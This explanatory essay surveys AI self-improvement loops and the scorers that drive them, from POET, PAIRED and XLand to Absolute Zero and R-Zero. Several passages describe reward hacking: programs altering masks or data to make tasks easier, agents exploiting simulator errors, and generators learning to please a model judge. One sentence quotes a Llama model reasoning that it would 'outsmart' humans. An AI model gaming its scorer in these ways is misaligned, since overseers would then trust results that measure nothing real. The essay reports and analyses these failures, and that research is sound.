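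Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, within about three months of the set's creation. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The list can run out like any other benchmark, but the same checker will work on the next list. Bloom's website alone had 652 open problems when he made his selection, and models might also set problems for themselves.

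A test can also be too hard to guide a self-improvement loop. Four of the five models scored zero, so the benchmark could not rank those four, and a version that had nearly found a proof would score no better than one that had made no progress. AlphaZero avoided this problem because it played against itself, so its opponent was also a beginner at the start. Most of AlphaEvolve's problems avoid it because partial progress, such as removing one multiplication or adding one sphere, raises the score.

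Formal checking widens the range of problems that a program can score. In some earlier benchmarks of open problems, the solution was an object, such as a particular polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems instead require a proof that something is always true, and Lean can check such proofs.

However, translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it for people. An OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the proof relied on. A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test. Human grading avoids this problem but takes much more effort. In one recent project, thirty experts reviewed 39 written proofs, and they would have to repeat the work for every new system.

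Lean also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving. Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". A system that only needed valid proofs could produce endless true statements that interest no one.

### Anthropic's speed-up task

Scoring code by how fast it runs works on the same principle. The people who wrote Anthropic's training-code exercise only needed a way to time the code and check that it still worked. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold in a year, and they did not need to know that such a result was possible.

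The score has no maximum set by people, but it does have a physical one, because the chips can perform only so many operations per second. It is unclear how close the models are to that limit. Anthropic cautions that the result isn't a real-world training speed-up, and AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time shows how large the difference can be. Experts had already optimised Google's code, and the change affected only one routine, whereas Anthropic's exercise probably starts from much less efficient code. The result is good evidence that models have surpassed people at this kind of optimisation, but it doesn't show how much a real training run could still be optimised.

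### Which parts of AI research a program can score

To take a system past human ability, a scorer has to be fast enough, and use little enough compute, to run on hundreds or thousands of candidates. It also has to give an objective result and be hard to exploit. Scorers for speeding up existing code meet these conditions best. A program can time a rewritten matrix routine in seconds and compare its output with the original's. Much of the work on compilers, chip circuits and job scheduling is similar, because the old version shows what the new one must do.

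Finding better ways to train small models also qualifies, but it requires more precautions. In Jin and colleagues' environment, 900 candidates would need only about 45 hours on a machine with eight chips. Besides fixing the error formula, the environment must require programs to use its own training and test data, and stop them from changing the masks that control which text the model can see. Otherwise a program could reach the target by making the task easier.

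Ideas that only help the largest models are much harder to score, even if the measurement is objective. AlphaEvolve can use only about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, and training a frontier model takes vastly more. A loop therefore has to rely on small-scale trials, whose results may not carry over. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, the results did not carry over cleanly.

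Choosing research problems meets none of the conditions, because the value of a research direction may take years to become clear and experts disagree about it. Anthropic says people still have an advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Some safety questions are similar, such as whether a model will behave well in situations that nobody has thought to test.

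Anthropic has tried to measure one part of this judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unproductive path, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

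But these were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. At 127 others where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge is also a Claude model, so a loop trained on this measure could learn to make suggestions the judge prefers, whether or not they are better.

How much this matters for self-improvement depends on how much of AI research can be scored. If automation made 80% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would go only five times faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude now writes code faster than the company's staff can review it.

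## POET, XLand and OMNI-EPIC: environments generated to match the learner

AlphaZero's games got harder as it improved because it always played against its own latest version. An agent that is learning to walk or to fix bugs has no such opponent, so its harder tasks must come from somewhere else. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggested letting the tasks evolve along with the agent. Other researchers had already tried this in simple simulated worlds, before language models could write usable code. Their programs generate an environment, run agents in it and use the scores to decide what to generate next. If this works, at least part of premise 2 of the ceiling argument is false, because the test doesn't stay fixed while the loop runs.

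### What open-endedness means

People in this field call their goal open-endedness. For a long time they used the word loosely, for any process that keeps producing new and interesting things, as biological evolution does. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it an exact definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be designs, proofs or successive versions of an agent. An observer sees them one by one and learns to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing everything up to time t, and let E be the expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

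- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The novelty condition requires that an observer who stopped learning today would always meet a more surprising artifact later. The learnability condition requires that seeing more of the sequence always makes later artifacts easier to predict.

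AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, passes if the artifacts are the successive versions produced by its training. It won with moves that professional players considered improbable. People who studied its play did better against it, but training kept producing versions that could beat them.

A television showing random static fails because, although it is learnable, it stops being novel. The observer soon learns that every pixel is random, and after that no later frame is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails for the opposite reason. Each channel is a surprise, but watching the earlier ones does not help the observer predict the next.

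Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the time horizon. Hughes and colleagues say a system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, who already knows them all. Their definition also lets a system count as open-ended for a limited time. AlphaGo presumably qualifies only in this sense, since it can't improve beyond perfect play.

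The definition does not require the artifacts to be good. A system could satisfy both conditions by designing increasingly strange aircraft that never fly, unless the observer is trying to predict how well they fly. Open-endedness is therefore not the same as self-improvement, although a self-improvement loop that never stalls would probably need to be open-ended. If a system's products became too complex for people to learn from, the system would no longer be open-ended for them, even if it remained so for another AI.

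### How POET generates terrain

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates obstacle courses while it trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. The walker's score rises with the distance it covers, and a fall subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. A walker solves a course if it reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

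POET describes each course with a short list of numbers: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET may copy that course with random changes, such as slightly wider gaps. It keeps a copy only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. This rule, called the minimal criterion, removes courses that are too hard or too easy for the walker. POET gives priority to the remaining copies that are least like earlier courses. When the population is full, it removes the oldest course.

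POET also regularly tries each walker on the other courses and replaces a course's own walker if another does better, either immediately or after brief training. Each of the three main runs made about 19,000 such comparisons, and roughly half led to a replacement.

In one POET run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The original walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. It had trained only on flat ground and never learned to stand, even after 3,000 more iterations.

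### Whether direct training could have worked

To test whether POET's detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch, with the same learning algorithm, on courses that POET had generated and solved. On three courses with wide gaps, rugged ground and high stumps, the best score in five attempts at each was 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve them. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

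They also tried a conventional curriculum, which began with flat ground and made the course a little more like the target each time the walker succeeded. Walkers trained this way often solved POET's easier courses but fell well short on the harder ones. When they ran POET without transfers between courses, it solved no course in the hardest category.

These comparisons favour POET in two ways. POET had already solved every target course, so the other methods could at best match it. The curriculum also got only as much training as the line of courses that led to each target, an amount that leaves out the training POET used on the rest of its population. The experiments show that POET found skills that the two direct methods missed, but not that it is an efficient way to solve a course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching such a course.

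The failed walkers faced a test too hard to guide them, as did most of the models that attempted FrontierMath Erdős. A self-improvement loop that trains only on its main target tasks could get stuck in the same way.

### When POET runs out of terrain

The numbers in POET's list have fixed maximum values, which limits how hard the courses can become. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add parts to this network without limit, so in theory it can produce any landscape.

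They also needed a new way to recognise a novel course, since there were no longer any stump heights to compare. They ranked all the walkers on each course and treated a course as new if the order differed from those on the existing courses. A walker that lifts one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and may rank last there, but it may rank first among tall stumps. This measure works in any environment. It also suits benchmarks, because a test that ranks agents in the same order as existing tests reveals little new about them.

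Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far, and that some walker later solved. In the original POET, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. In the enhanced version, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

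Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect the count to level off, because the walker's body never changes and there will eventually be no new obstacles it could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the world of obstacle courses and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded. Confirming that would require an experiment in a world without such a limit.

### PAIRED and minimax regret

People picked POET's limits of 50 and 300 points for one kind of walker. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a rule that would find the right difficulty automatically. Their method, PAIRED, rewards the environment generator according to regret, the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the learner's score. Rewarding the generator for making the learner fail doesn't work, because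 the easiest way to do that is to build an impossible environment.

Nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly generated maze, so PAIRED trains a second agent as a rival to the learner and uses its score as an estimate:

regret = U<sup>θ</sup>(π<sup>A</sup>) − U<sup>θ</sup>(π<sup>P</sup>)

where θ is the design of the maze, U<sup>θ</sup> is the total reward an agent collects in it, π<sup>A</sup> is the rival (the "antagonist") and π<sup>P</sup> is the learner (the "protagonist"). The generator and the rival both train to increase this quantity, while the learner trains to reduce it.

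Suppose that reaching the goal is worth up to 1 point, with a small deduction for every step taken. Early in training, the scores in four mazes might look like this:

| Maze | Rival's score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Long winding maze | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

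A generator rewarded for making the learner fail would do equally well with the winding maze and the walled-in goal. A generator rewarded for regret gets nothing for the walled-in goal, because the rival fails there too, and nothing for the empty room, because both agents succeed. It gets the most reward for the maze with one wall, because the rival reaches the goal in fewer steps there than in the winding maze. Once the learner can walk around a wall, that maze no longer brings any reward, and the generator does better with the winding one. The difficulty therefore rises with the learner's ability without anyone setting a threshold.

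Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither the learner nor the generator and rival acting together could do better by changing, the learner's policy achieves

min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>θ, π′</sub> [U<sup>θ</sup>(π′) − U<sup>θ</sup>(π)]

This is minimax regret, meaning the learner has minimized its largest possible regret over every maze the generator could build. If success is clearly worth more than failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax-regret learner will too. But training with several agents doesn't always reach an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't guarantee this result in practice.

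In the experiments, the generator placed the agent, the goal and the walls on a grid. Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on human-designed mazes. In Labyrinth, PAIRED's learners reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for learners whose generator was rewarded for making them fail and 0% for learners trained on random layouts. In another maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups failed every time. These differences are large, but PAIRED's learners still failed in most attempts, and the mazes were far simpler than a real codebase.

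Estimating regret with a rival also fails to distinguish solvable mazes that the rival can't solve yet from impossible ones, because the estimate is zero for both. The generator therefore gets no reward for proposing tasks beyond the abilities of both agents.

Luck can also inflate regret. To reduce noise, PAIRED compares the rival's best result over several attempts with the learner's average. In a maze that forks, with the goal out of sight down one branch and time to try only one, both agents can only guess. With four attempts, the rival reaches the goal at least once 94% of the time, while the learner succeeds in half of its attempts. If reaching the goal is worth 1 point, the generator is rewarded with an average regret of about 0.44 for a maze from which the learner can learn nothing, much like the television that keeps switching channels.

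### XLand

POET and PAIRED vary the terrain but keep a single goal. In 2021 DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates both the terrain and the games (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). A program arranges ready-made tiles into a walled landscape and adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players each carry a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or briefly removes an object or player.

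Goals are combinations of simple conditions that the simulator can check, such as being near, on or holding something, or seeing another player. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the other player and the hider's is not to be seen. A more complex goal might be met either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or by seeing an opponent who isn't holding anything. A game lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes, and a player earns 1 point for every step at which its goal is met.

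The agents trained on 700,000 games, and the system kept adjusting which ones they played according to how well they were doing. Stooke and colleagues found that training on a fixed distribution of games did not succeed. Scores from different games aren't comparable, because some goals can easily be satisfied for the full two minutes and others only for a moment. The system therefore rescaled the scores and updated the scale as each generation of agents improved on the best scores. As in PAIRED, the standard for a good score came from agents rather than people.

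Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on games it had never played, and it scored in every one that a person could solve. It also played Capture the Flag reasonably well, although they had excluded that game from training. Scoring is a low standard, since the agent only has to meet its goal for one step out of 900. Still, it was an advance to avoid total failure across so many games, because earlier game-playing agents could fail completely when their goals changed. The unfamiliar games used the same kinds of cubes, floors and conditions as the training games, so the result does not show how the agent would cope with other kinds of objects or conditions.

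A successor called AdA, from 2023, had 25 billion task variants, but according to Hughes and colleagues it produced fewer new abilities after about a month of training. AdA would have had to try nearly 10,000 variants a second to get through them all in that time, so it probably ran out of new kinds of task long before it had tried every variant. Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, and report that increasing either one helped.

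### Spaces that people defined

All these systems choose their own environments, but from a space that people laid out.

| System | What the generator can vary | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Size and number of obstacles, roughness of the ground | The walker's body and the scoring formula |
| PAIRED | Positions of the agent, the goal and the walls | The grid and the task of reaching the goal |
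| XLand | Landscape, objects, players and goals | The tiles, the gadgets and the conditions that goals can use |

The ceiling argument therefore still applies, but to the space of environments instead of a single test. These generators postpone saturation by finding harder environments until none are left that the agent could solve and learn from. That can take much longer than exhausting 50 bug reports, and Enhanced POET shows that a richer space extends the process further.

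The restrictions also make the scores reliable. XLand can score any game it generates because people wrote code to check each condition a goal can use. Every POET course uses the same scoring formula, so one course can't have a faulty scorer unless they all do. SWE-bench Verified had no such protection, and many of its tasks rejected correct answers. A generator that could invent any task would also have to invent a way to score it, and could get that wrong.

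### OMNI-EPIC and models of interestingness

OMNI-EPIC (Faldor and colleagues, 2024) removes most of the restrictions on the space of possible environments. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it uses language models to write environments as program code and a frozen model to filter out tasks that are not interesting enough. Code can describe any environment that a computer can run, including ones people would not have planned for.

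The judge is there because so large a space is full of tasks that are new but pointless. A generator could produce endless tasks such as stacking three blocks, then four, then four in a different colour. Hughes and colleagues say the main difficulty in this field has been finding things that are both new and interesting to people. They argue that language models can help because the models have learned what people find interesting from training on huge amounts of human writing.

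However, a task may sound fascinating without teaching the agent anything, and the agent may learn something essential from a dull one. POET and PAIRED instead test whether an environment suits an agent by running the agent in it. The walker learned to stand up because of a course with a few small stumps, which hardly anyone would have picked to improve its performance on flat ground.

Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance which steps will lead to a distant achievement. The microwave oven, for instance, came out of radar research. If they are right, a judge with human tastes will reject some of the tasks that would have mattered most later. Hughes and colleagues worry instead that a system with no guidance could spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins.

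Both risks are real, and it would take experiments to tell which is larger. One could run the same generator twice, once with a judge of how interesting the environments are and once with a filter based on how much agents learn, and compare the resulting agents on held-out tasks. SPADE, a system from August 2026, goes back to measured performance and trains its environment writer with a form of regret.

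It also matters that the judge is frozen, because the observer in the definition of open-endedness learns from every artifact, so what was new last week may be routine today. A frozen model can take earlier tasks into account only if they appear in its prompt, and its standard for what is interesting stays the same as the agent moves into areas that nobody has written about. If a loop also trained the generator to score well with the judge, Goodhart's law would apply, and the generator could learn to write tasks that merely sound interesting.

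People no longer write the tasks in such a system, but their writing still influences which tasks the agent practises. This limits what the agent learns, but not how well it learns it. People invented Go because they found it interesting, and AlphaGo still surpassed them at it. The abilities the agent is most likely to miss are those that would be useful to an AI system but that people have never had a reason to care about.

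### Learned world models

Researchers can train a model to act as a simulator instead of writing one. Hughes and colleagues suggested in 2024 that video models such as Genie and Sora could eventually supply far larger and more realistic task spaces than hand-built simulators, if paired with learned reward models. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a fast-growing body of work on text world models, which simulate environments for agents that work with text. Given the current state and an action, such as a web page and a click, such a model predicts the text that would come back. An agent can then practise shopping online or running commands without acting on a real website or computer.

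These models learn from records of real or simulated interactions. WebWorld uses 1.06 million sequences of actions collected on real websites. In Simia, a language model played the user, the agent and the environment all at once, and produced more than 90,000 artificial interactions from a handful of examples. Li and colleagues observe that data of this kind gets cheaper but less realistic as it moves further from the real environment.

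In two structured text worlds, ALFWorld and SciWorld, such models predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time. But if errors were independent, only about 61% of 50-step episodes would be error-free. An agent that trains in these episodes may learn to rely on the errors. For example, if the model tends to predict an order confirmation whenever the agent clicks a button marked "buy", the agent can get the confirmation without learning to fill in the address first.

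The 99% figure measures how faithfully a model imitates a world, not whether training in it makes agents more capable. Li and colleagues treat usefulness to agents as a separate question.

A world model, as Li and colleagues define it, returns only the next state, so something still has to decide whether the agent completed its task. If the model's output is structured, a program can check it, for instance by looking for the right item in the shopping basket. If the output is free text, the scorer is usually another model, or even the same one. Errors in the simulated world and errors in the scoring could then reinforce each other.

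Li and colleagues distinguish models that predict what happens from models that write a program to determine it. A program gives the same result each time and enforces its rules, but somebody or something has to work them out first. Prediction is more flexible and suits situations that are hard to reduce to rules, such as a conversation with a customer.

Prediction is less suitable when nobody knows the answer yet. Hughes and colleagues argue that to create new knowledge, a system must test its ideas against a source of evidence. A world model that has learned from past experiments can predict whether a new way of training neural networks will work, but the agent has to run it to find out.

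## Absolute Zero and R-Zero: models that set their own problems

A simulated world gives an agent somewhere to practise, but the agent still needs tasks. Since 2025, researchers have had language models write their own tasks. In proposer-solver self-play, a model acting as proposer sets a problem, a model acting as solver attempts it, and training rewards both. This resembles POET and PAIRED, except that the proposer generates questions instead of terrain.

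Most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on questions and answers that people have collected. *LongZero* (2026) describes a line of work that uses neither, and lists extensions to games and agents. Two systems from 2025 started much of this work. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, while R-Zero has no outside check and takes a vote among the solver's own answers.

### Three kinds of task from one program

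Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, worry that human-written tasks would have little left to teach an AI system that had surpassed people. In their system, one language model plays both roles. Each task starts from a program p and an input i, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, o = p(i). The solver then sees only part of this:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
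- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces that output.
- In induction, it sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on the hidden half.

The interpreter discards programs that crash, import certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. The researchers supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. After that, the prompt contained a few of the proposer's earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

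The proposer earns a learnability reward, which depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

r<sub>propose</sub> = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer gets no reward for tasks that are impossible or trivial. The formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver only just manages, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. Proposing such hard tasks is risky, because the proposer gets nothing if every attempt fails. If the solver makes eight attempts and succeeds each time with probability q, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)<sup>8</sup>, which is highest when q is about 26%.

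### One task through the loop

Suppose the proposer writes a program that takes a whole number, repeatedly halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. The proposer chooses 7 as the input. The interpreter runs the program and returns 16, which is the correct answer whether or not the model could have worked it out.

In a deduction task, the solver is given the program and the number 7. If two of its eight attempts give the right answer, 16, then s is 0.25 and the proposer gets a reward of 0.75. The solver gets 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one in the correct format. Training then subtracts the average reward for the same role and type of task, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If half the deduction answers in the batch are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so a right answer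 counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The update makes the reasoning that led to 16 more likely. If 0.75 is above average for a proposal, the update also makes the model more likely to write similar programs, since both roles use the same weights.

In an abduction task, the solver gets the program and its output, 16. It could answer 7 or 65,536, which reaches 1 after 16 halvings. The interpreter accepts either because it runs the program on the solver's answer instead of comparing the answer with the original input.

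Once the solver always answers 16, the deduction task earns the proposer no reward, so the proposer has to find a harder one. It could keep the program and change the input to 27, which takes 111 steps, but that task is harder mainly because it is longer. The learnability reward measures how often the solver fails, so it can't distinguish tasks that teach a new skill from tasks that are just tedious.

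### What Absolute Zero achieved, and what people supplied

Zhao and colleagues trained several small open models this way and tested them on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6.

But that model had started from a general version of the same base. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored only 46.8, so its lead depends on the choice of starting model. In mathematics, the specialised version of Absolute Zero scored 39.1, behind the best model trained on curated mathematics problems, which scored 45.8. Its mathematics score had still risen by 15.2 points, though it had trained only on its own coding tasks.

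More capable models gained more. The code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks similar to those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from another family, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when trained on curated problems.

The learnability reward contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general 7-billion-parameter model still reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 with both roles trained and 39.8 before training. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on checked tasks rather than from learning to choose them. Task variety mattered more than this reward, since using deduction tasks alone lowered the score to 43.3.

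"Zero data" in the paper's title means no collected problems or answers. The base models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. People also chose Python and the three types of task, wrote the prompts and reward formulas, and picked the benchmarks used to test whether the training worked.

Zhao and colleagues say such a system still needs oversight. The Llama version once wrote, while reasoning, that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage doesn't establish that the model had this aim, but the interpreter checks only the answers, so nothing in the loop discourages such reasoning.

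### R-Zero: a vote in place of an answer key

An interpreter only helps with questions that have been expressed as programs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to work without an interpreter and tests it on mathematics questions written in ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the same base model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. They take turns training, with one frozen while the other learns.

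The solver answers every question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the challenger earns:

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The challenger's reward is 1 when half the solver's answers agree and falls to 0 when they all do. The challenger loses some of this reward if the question closely resembles others in the same batch. Once trained, the challenger writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers agreed, and earns 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

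Unlike Absolute Zero's success rate, which measures correctness, p measures agreement among the solver's answers. Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 five times, 14 three times and 9 twice. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, and the challenger earns the full reward. If the true answer is 14, training rewards the mistake and discourages the correct answer. The solver's answers may also differ because the question is ambiguous, so an ambiguous question can earn the challenger as much as a hard one. This is partly why Huang and colleagues use the filter, since very low agreement often indicates a badly posed question.

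Huang and colleagues support the 50% target with a theoretical result. The distance between the solver's current behaviour and the best possible behaviour has a lower bound proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's chance of earning the reward. This bound is largest when p is one half. But "best possible" here means best at earning the reward, so if a question's label is wrong, the best possible solver gives the wrong answer every time.

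### Three rounds of progress, then a decline

Huang and colleagues followed a 4-billion-parameter model through four rounds. They checked the labels against answers from Gemini, a much stronger Google model.

| Stage | Average mathematics score | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| Round 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

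The score rose 5.5 points in the first round and was up 6.5 points by the third, then fell 2.6 points in the fourth. A separate check against OpenAI's GPT-4o found that 79%, 69% and 63% of the labels were correct in the first three rounds. Gemini and GPT-4o can both be wrong, and the two checks differ a good deal, but both showed label accuracy falling steadily.

The labels got worse because the challenger succeeded in making its questions harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. A vote produces a good label when the right answer is the most common one, even if most answers are wrong. If a solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different answers, a large enough vote will nearly always find the right one, and training on it can raise the solver's accuracy well above 40%.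 But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, training on the vote makes the solver more confident in that mistake. *CoVerRL*, a 2026 paper on training with voted labels, calls this the "consensus trap". As the model's answers become less varied, its systematic errors get harder to detect.

Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, whereas the largest kept improving until fewer than half were correct. They suggest that training only on self-generated text may make a model's output less varied and amplify its biases. Their comparison rules out a single level of label accuracy at which every model starts to decline, but bad labels could still be a cause, because a larger model may tolerate more of them.

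R-Zero did worse when one model played both roles. Its score peaked at 47.3 after the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but the interpreter supplies its answers, so overconfidence can't corrupt them.

The improvement also carried over to other subjects. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2 after three rounds. But the size of such gains depends on how researchers measure the starting point. On one of these tests, MMLU-Pro, one version of the paper reports a score of 37.4% for the untrained model and another reports 50.6%, while the two versions' scores after training differ by only about four points.

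R-Zero removed the need for people to write questions, but in these experiments its models stopped improving after three rounds, when they were still far below human experts. The results don't support first author Chengsong Huang's claim to VentureBeat that AI trained this way is "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data".

### Who writes the task and who decides what is correct

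People can let a model write the tasks while keeping an outside check on the answers, or they can write the tasks themselves and let the model check the answers.

| | An outside source decides the answer | The model's own answers decide |
|---|---|---|
| People write the problems | Ordinary training with an answer key | Training on collected problems without answers |
| A model writes the problems | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |

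Premise 2 of the ceiling argument, that people build the test and it stays fixed, treats setting the tasks and checking the answers as one job. In Absolute Zero, people write none of the tasks and the tasks keep changing, so the premise is false for the tasks. It still holds for the checking, because people built the interpreter and its rules never change. But fixed rules did not keep AlphaZero at a human level, and there is no obvious human-level limit to predicting what a program will do. However, Absolute Zero can only practise on problems that deterministic programs can express.

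In R-Zero, people supply neither the tasks nor the answers. The solver's own votes determine which answers count as correct, so the scoring can improve as the solver does. But the scoring did not keep up as the questions got harder.

R-Zero nevertheless did slightly better than Absolute Zero when Huang and colleagues compared them from the same starting models. R-Zero's average mathematics score was 49.9 against Absolute Zero's 46.4 with 4 billion parameters, and 53.7 against 52.7 with 8 billion. R-Zero was trained on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on code, which may explain the difference. To compare the scorers fairly, researchers would need to train two solvers on the same questions, one with voted labels and one with checked answers, and continue well past the third round.

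### Schaul's three conditions

Whether a system can keep improving without anything from outside is a more general question. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers an agent inside a closed system, one with no inputs or outputs. An observer outside judges the agent's performance but can't send that judgement back in. The agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward formula or a critic. Schaul argues that it can master any capability the observer wants if three conditions hold:

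- Feedback: the substitute carries enough information to learn from, and stays aligned with what the observer wants.
- Coverage: the agent keeps generating experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent has enough capacity, computing power and memory.

Schaul assumes that computing power will keep growing, so he sets the third condition aside and treats the other two as the limits in principle. He considers feedback especially difficult, because an agent can use it to correct its behaviour but has no way to correct the feedback itself. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but a system that collects them is no longer closed. Training a model to imitate those preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

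R-Zero falls further short of Schaul's feedback condition each round. Absolute Zero's feedback is accurate for every task it sets, but Schaul also requires feedback to align with what the observer wants. If the observer wants a model that is good at mathematics, a reward for predicting programs is aligned only as far as the two skills overlap. Coverage is also doubtful, because a model that sets its own exercises can keep returning to the same few skills.

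Schaul's remedy is to let the agent play many narrow language games, each with its own rules and scoring function. It is much easier to write a reliable scorer for one narrow game than for everything at once. Something still has to choose the games, and Schaul calls this the "meta-critic". It can judge a game after the agent has played it for a while, which is easier than predicting whether the game will help. But the meta-critic is also a scorer, so it has to be aligned too, though less precisely.

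This position paper contains definitions and arguments but no experiments or proofs. Its main claim is nearly true by definition, because little could stop an agent that sees everything it needs to see, gets the right feedback on it and has enough capacity to learn. The conditions are more useful for working out why a particular loop has stalled than for predicting whether one will.

### The gap between generating and verifying

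Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the feedback condition into something they can measure. They study a loop in which a model answers questions, judges its own answers and then trains on the ones it rated highly. Let J(f) be the expected quality of the answers from a generator f, as measured against the truth. Let f[w(û<sub>g</sub>)] be the same generator after a verifier g has filtered or reweighted its answers. The generation-verification gap is:

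gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û<sub>g</sub>)]) − J(f)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question and 40 are right. It then judges its answers and keeps 50, of which 28 are right. Filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 56%, a gap of 16 percentage points. A model that kept answers at random would have a gap of zero, and one that tended to reject right answers more often than wrong ones would have a negative gap.

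If the next model reproduces the quality of the filtered answers to within a small error ε, then:

J(f<sub>t+1</sub>) − J(f<sub>t</sub>) ≥ gap − ε

Under the same condition, the improvement can't exceed gap + ε. A model that judges its answers no better than chance can gain almost nothing from a round of this training.

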